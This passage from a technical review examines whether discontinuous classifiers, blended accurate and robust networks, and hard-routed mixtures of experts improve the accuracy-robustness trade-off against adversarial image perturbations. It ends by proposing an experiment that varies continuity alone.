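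Xiao and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.031. Replacing ReLU with a discontinuous activation that kept a tenth of each layer's values lowered clean accuracy from 83.5% to 78.9% and raised robust accuracy under the attacks they tried from 43.6% to 50.7%. Across CIFAR-10 and SVHN, only four of the 16 networks they tested with this activation had higher clean accuracy than the ReLU networks, by at most 0.9 points.

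The gain in robustness disappeared under a stronger attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) designed an attack on the whole network that worked despite the jumps. It reduced accuracy to 0.16% with adversarial training and to 0% without it. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the jumps make adversarial training worse. A likely reason is that the attack used during training also failed to find the damaging perturbations.

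These jumps differ from the ones Barati and colleagues recommend, which occur only where one local classifier takes over from another, so the result does not refute their proposal. It does show that a discontinuous network can look robust merely because standard attacks are bad at finding its adversarial examples.

### Blending an accurate network with a robust one

Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, combine an accurate network with a robust one. If these give class $i$ the probabilities $a_i(x)$ and $b_i(x)$, the combination gives it

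$$(1-\alpha)\,a_i(x)+\alpha\,b_i(x).$$

With a constant $\alpha$ this blend is continuous, because both networks are.

The blend relies on a difference in confidence between the two networks, which Bai and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 as the lead of the most probable class over the second. The robust network's lead averages only 0.434 when it mislabels a clean picture, while the accurate network's lead averages 0.982 when it is right. With $\alpha=0.6$, the blend therefore usually takes the accurate network's label, since $0.4\times0.982=0.39$ is more than $0.6\times0.434=0.26$. Under AutoAttack, the robust network's lead averages 0.774 when it is right, and $0.6\times0.774=0.46$ is more than 0.4, the most the accurate network can contribute. For any $\alpha\ge\tfrac12$, the blend keeps the robust network's label under attack if that network's lead never falls below $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$.

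They then trained a third network to choose $\alpha$ for each picture. Its last step is a sigmoid, which varies smoothly between 0 and 1, so the router is soft and the combined score is still continuous. For CIFAR-10, they combined an ordinary ResNet-18 with 95.28% clean accuracy and a TRADES network with 84.92% clean and 53.09% robust accuracy. The blend reached 91.51% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. The attack used gradients through all three networks and an extra term that pushed $\alpha$ towards the ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, the same procedure raised clean accuracy from 69.17% for the robust network alone to 80.90%, and lowered robust accuracy from 36.98% to 32.80%.

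With stronger components, the CIFAR-10 blend reached 95.23% clean accuracy and 68.06% accuracy when AutoAttack targeted the whole system. Its robust component alone reached 93.25% and 70.69%. Part of the gain in clean accuracy probably comes from extra data, because the accurate component was first trained on a large version of ImageNet. Wu and colleagues' vision transformer, a single network with no switch, scores higher than the blend on both measures.

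Bai and colleagues also prove that, if the classes are far enough apart, some choice of $\alpha$ for each picture makes the combination correct whenever either network is. In the proof, $\alpha$ jumps between 0 and 1, but the rule for choosing it requires the correct label. The router they trained works without the label, and its $\alpha$ does not jump.

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) developed *MixedNUTS*, a later version of the method that is discontinuous. They keep $\alpha$ fixed but replace the accurate network's probabilities with 1 for its chosen class and 0 for all others. They also transform the robust network's scores to widen the gap in confidence between its right and wrong answers. They tested the whole blend with attacks adapted to it. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy was 7.86 points higher than that of the best single robust network, and its robust accuracy was 0.87 points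 lower.

The jump in this method comes from setting a temperature $T$ to zero. Bai and colleagues divide the accurate network's scores by $T$ before converting them to probabilities, and $T=0$ means the limit in which the top class gets probability 1. Every positive $T$ gives a continuous blend. $T=0$ worked best of the values they tried, but a small enough positive $T$ gives the same labels on every test picture without a tie for the top score, because the probabilities approach 1 and 0 as $T$ shrinks towards zero. The benefit on clean pictures comes from the accurate network's greater confidence, which a continuous score can also have.

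### Hard routing in mixtures of experts

In a mixture of experts, a router decides how much each of several networks, the experts, contributes to the answer. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which Barati and colleagues cite in support of their view, blends an ordinary mixture with an adversarially trained one. Each mixture has four experts, and its router uses only the expert it ranks first, so the score can jump where the ranking changes. The continuity argument calls for switching between an accurate and a robust classifier. This system never does so, because the weight between the two mixtures is fixed, at 0.7 for the robust one in the main experiments.

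On CIFAR-10, the jointly trained system has 92.29% clean accuracy. Its accuracy is 54.55% when AutoAttack targets the whole system, but 45.55% when the attack targets only the ordinary mixture. Both attacks use the same perturbation budget of 8/255, so the second is also a valid attack on the whole system, and the system's robust accuracy is at most 45.55%. A simpler version, which combines the two mixtures without joint training, has 89.81% clean accuracy. Its accuracy is 33.64% under the attack on the whole system and 14.34% under the attack on the ordinary mixture.

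Hard routing may explain why the attack on the whole system was weaker. Zhang and colleagues report that an ordinary, undefended mixture kept 52.54% accuracy under PGD, but only 3.11% when the attack targeted the experts and left the routing weights out of the calculation. They also tried an attack that replaces the hard router with a smooth approximation. Accuracy fell only to 46.02%, so this attack still missed most of the errors that the first one had missed. They report this test for single mixtures but not for the blend.

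The upper bound of 45.55%, with 92.29% clean accuracy, is close to the 42.66% and 91.51% of Bai and colleagues' first blend, which uses a soft router. The comparison is rough because the component networks differ, but it doesn't suggest that hard routing helps. *Divided We Fall* (2025) proposes a mixture of experts with a soft gate, which also needs no jumps.

### An experiment that would isolate continuity

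None of these studies varies continuity alone. An experiment could do so with three networks that stay fixed after training: an accurate classifier, a robust classifier and a detector that gives each picture a number $m(x)$, which is higher for pictures that look attacked. The weight on the robust classifier would be

$$\alpha_s(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s\,(m(x)-c)}},$$

where $c$ is the detector's threshold and $s$ sets the steepness. For a picture with $m(x)=c+0.05$, the weight is 0.62 at $s=10$ and practically 1 at $s=1{,}000$. The combined score is continuous for every finite $s$, and it approaches a hard switch as $s$ grows. All versions have the same networks, the same training and the same information about each picture.

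If continuity were the obstacle, the accuracy of the soft versions would level off below that of the hard switch, however large $s$ became. Mathematically, it should not. On clean pictures, a large enough $s$ gives the same labels as the hard switch, except on pictures exactly at the threshold. The same should hold under attack, because if the hard switch withstands every perturbation of a picture, both of the classifiers it chooses between are right wherever it changes over, and a blend of two right answers is also right. The useful result would be how steep the switch has to be, and whether ordinary training can find a single network that does as well.

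The attack would have to target the whole system and work even though the hard switch gives no useful gradient at the threshold. Experimenters could attack each component separately, attack the softer versions and add attacks that use no gradients. They should then test every version on all the perturbed pictures, and count a version as robust on a picture only if none of the picture's perturbed copies causes an error. Otherwise the hard switch could appear more robust merely because attacks have more trouble finding its errors, as happened with the k-winners-take-all networks.

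Further comparisons would separate the other advantages that the pair had in Barati and colleagues' experiment.

| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| Hard switch and very steep soft switch | Continuity |
| Steep and gentle soft switches | Slope |
| Soft switch and a single network with as many weights, trained until its loss stops falling | Architecture and optimisation |
| The single network with and without a marker on attacked pictures | Information |
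| Any of these with small and large training sets | Estimation error |

CIFAR-10 would be a better test than MNIST, because robust networks lose more accuracy there. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy of 89% has a standard error of about 0.3 points. A difference of 0.4 points, like the one between $h$ and $g$ on natural MNIST images, therefore means little without repeated training runs and an image-by-image comparison.
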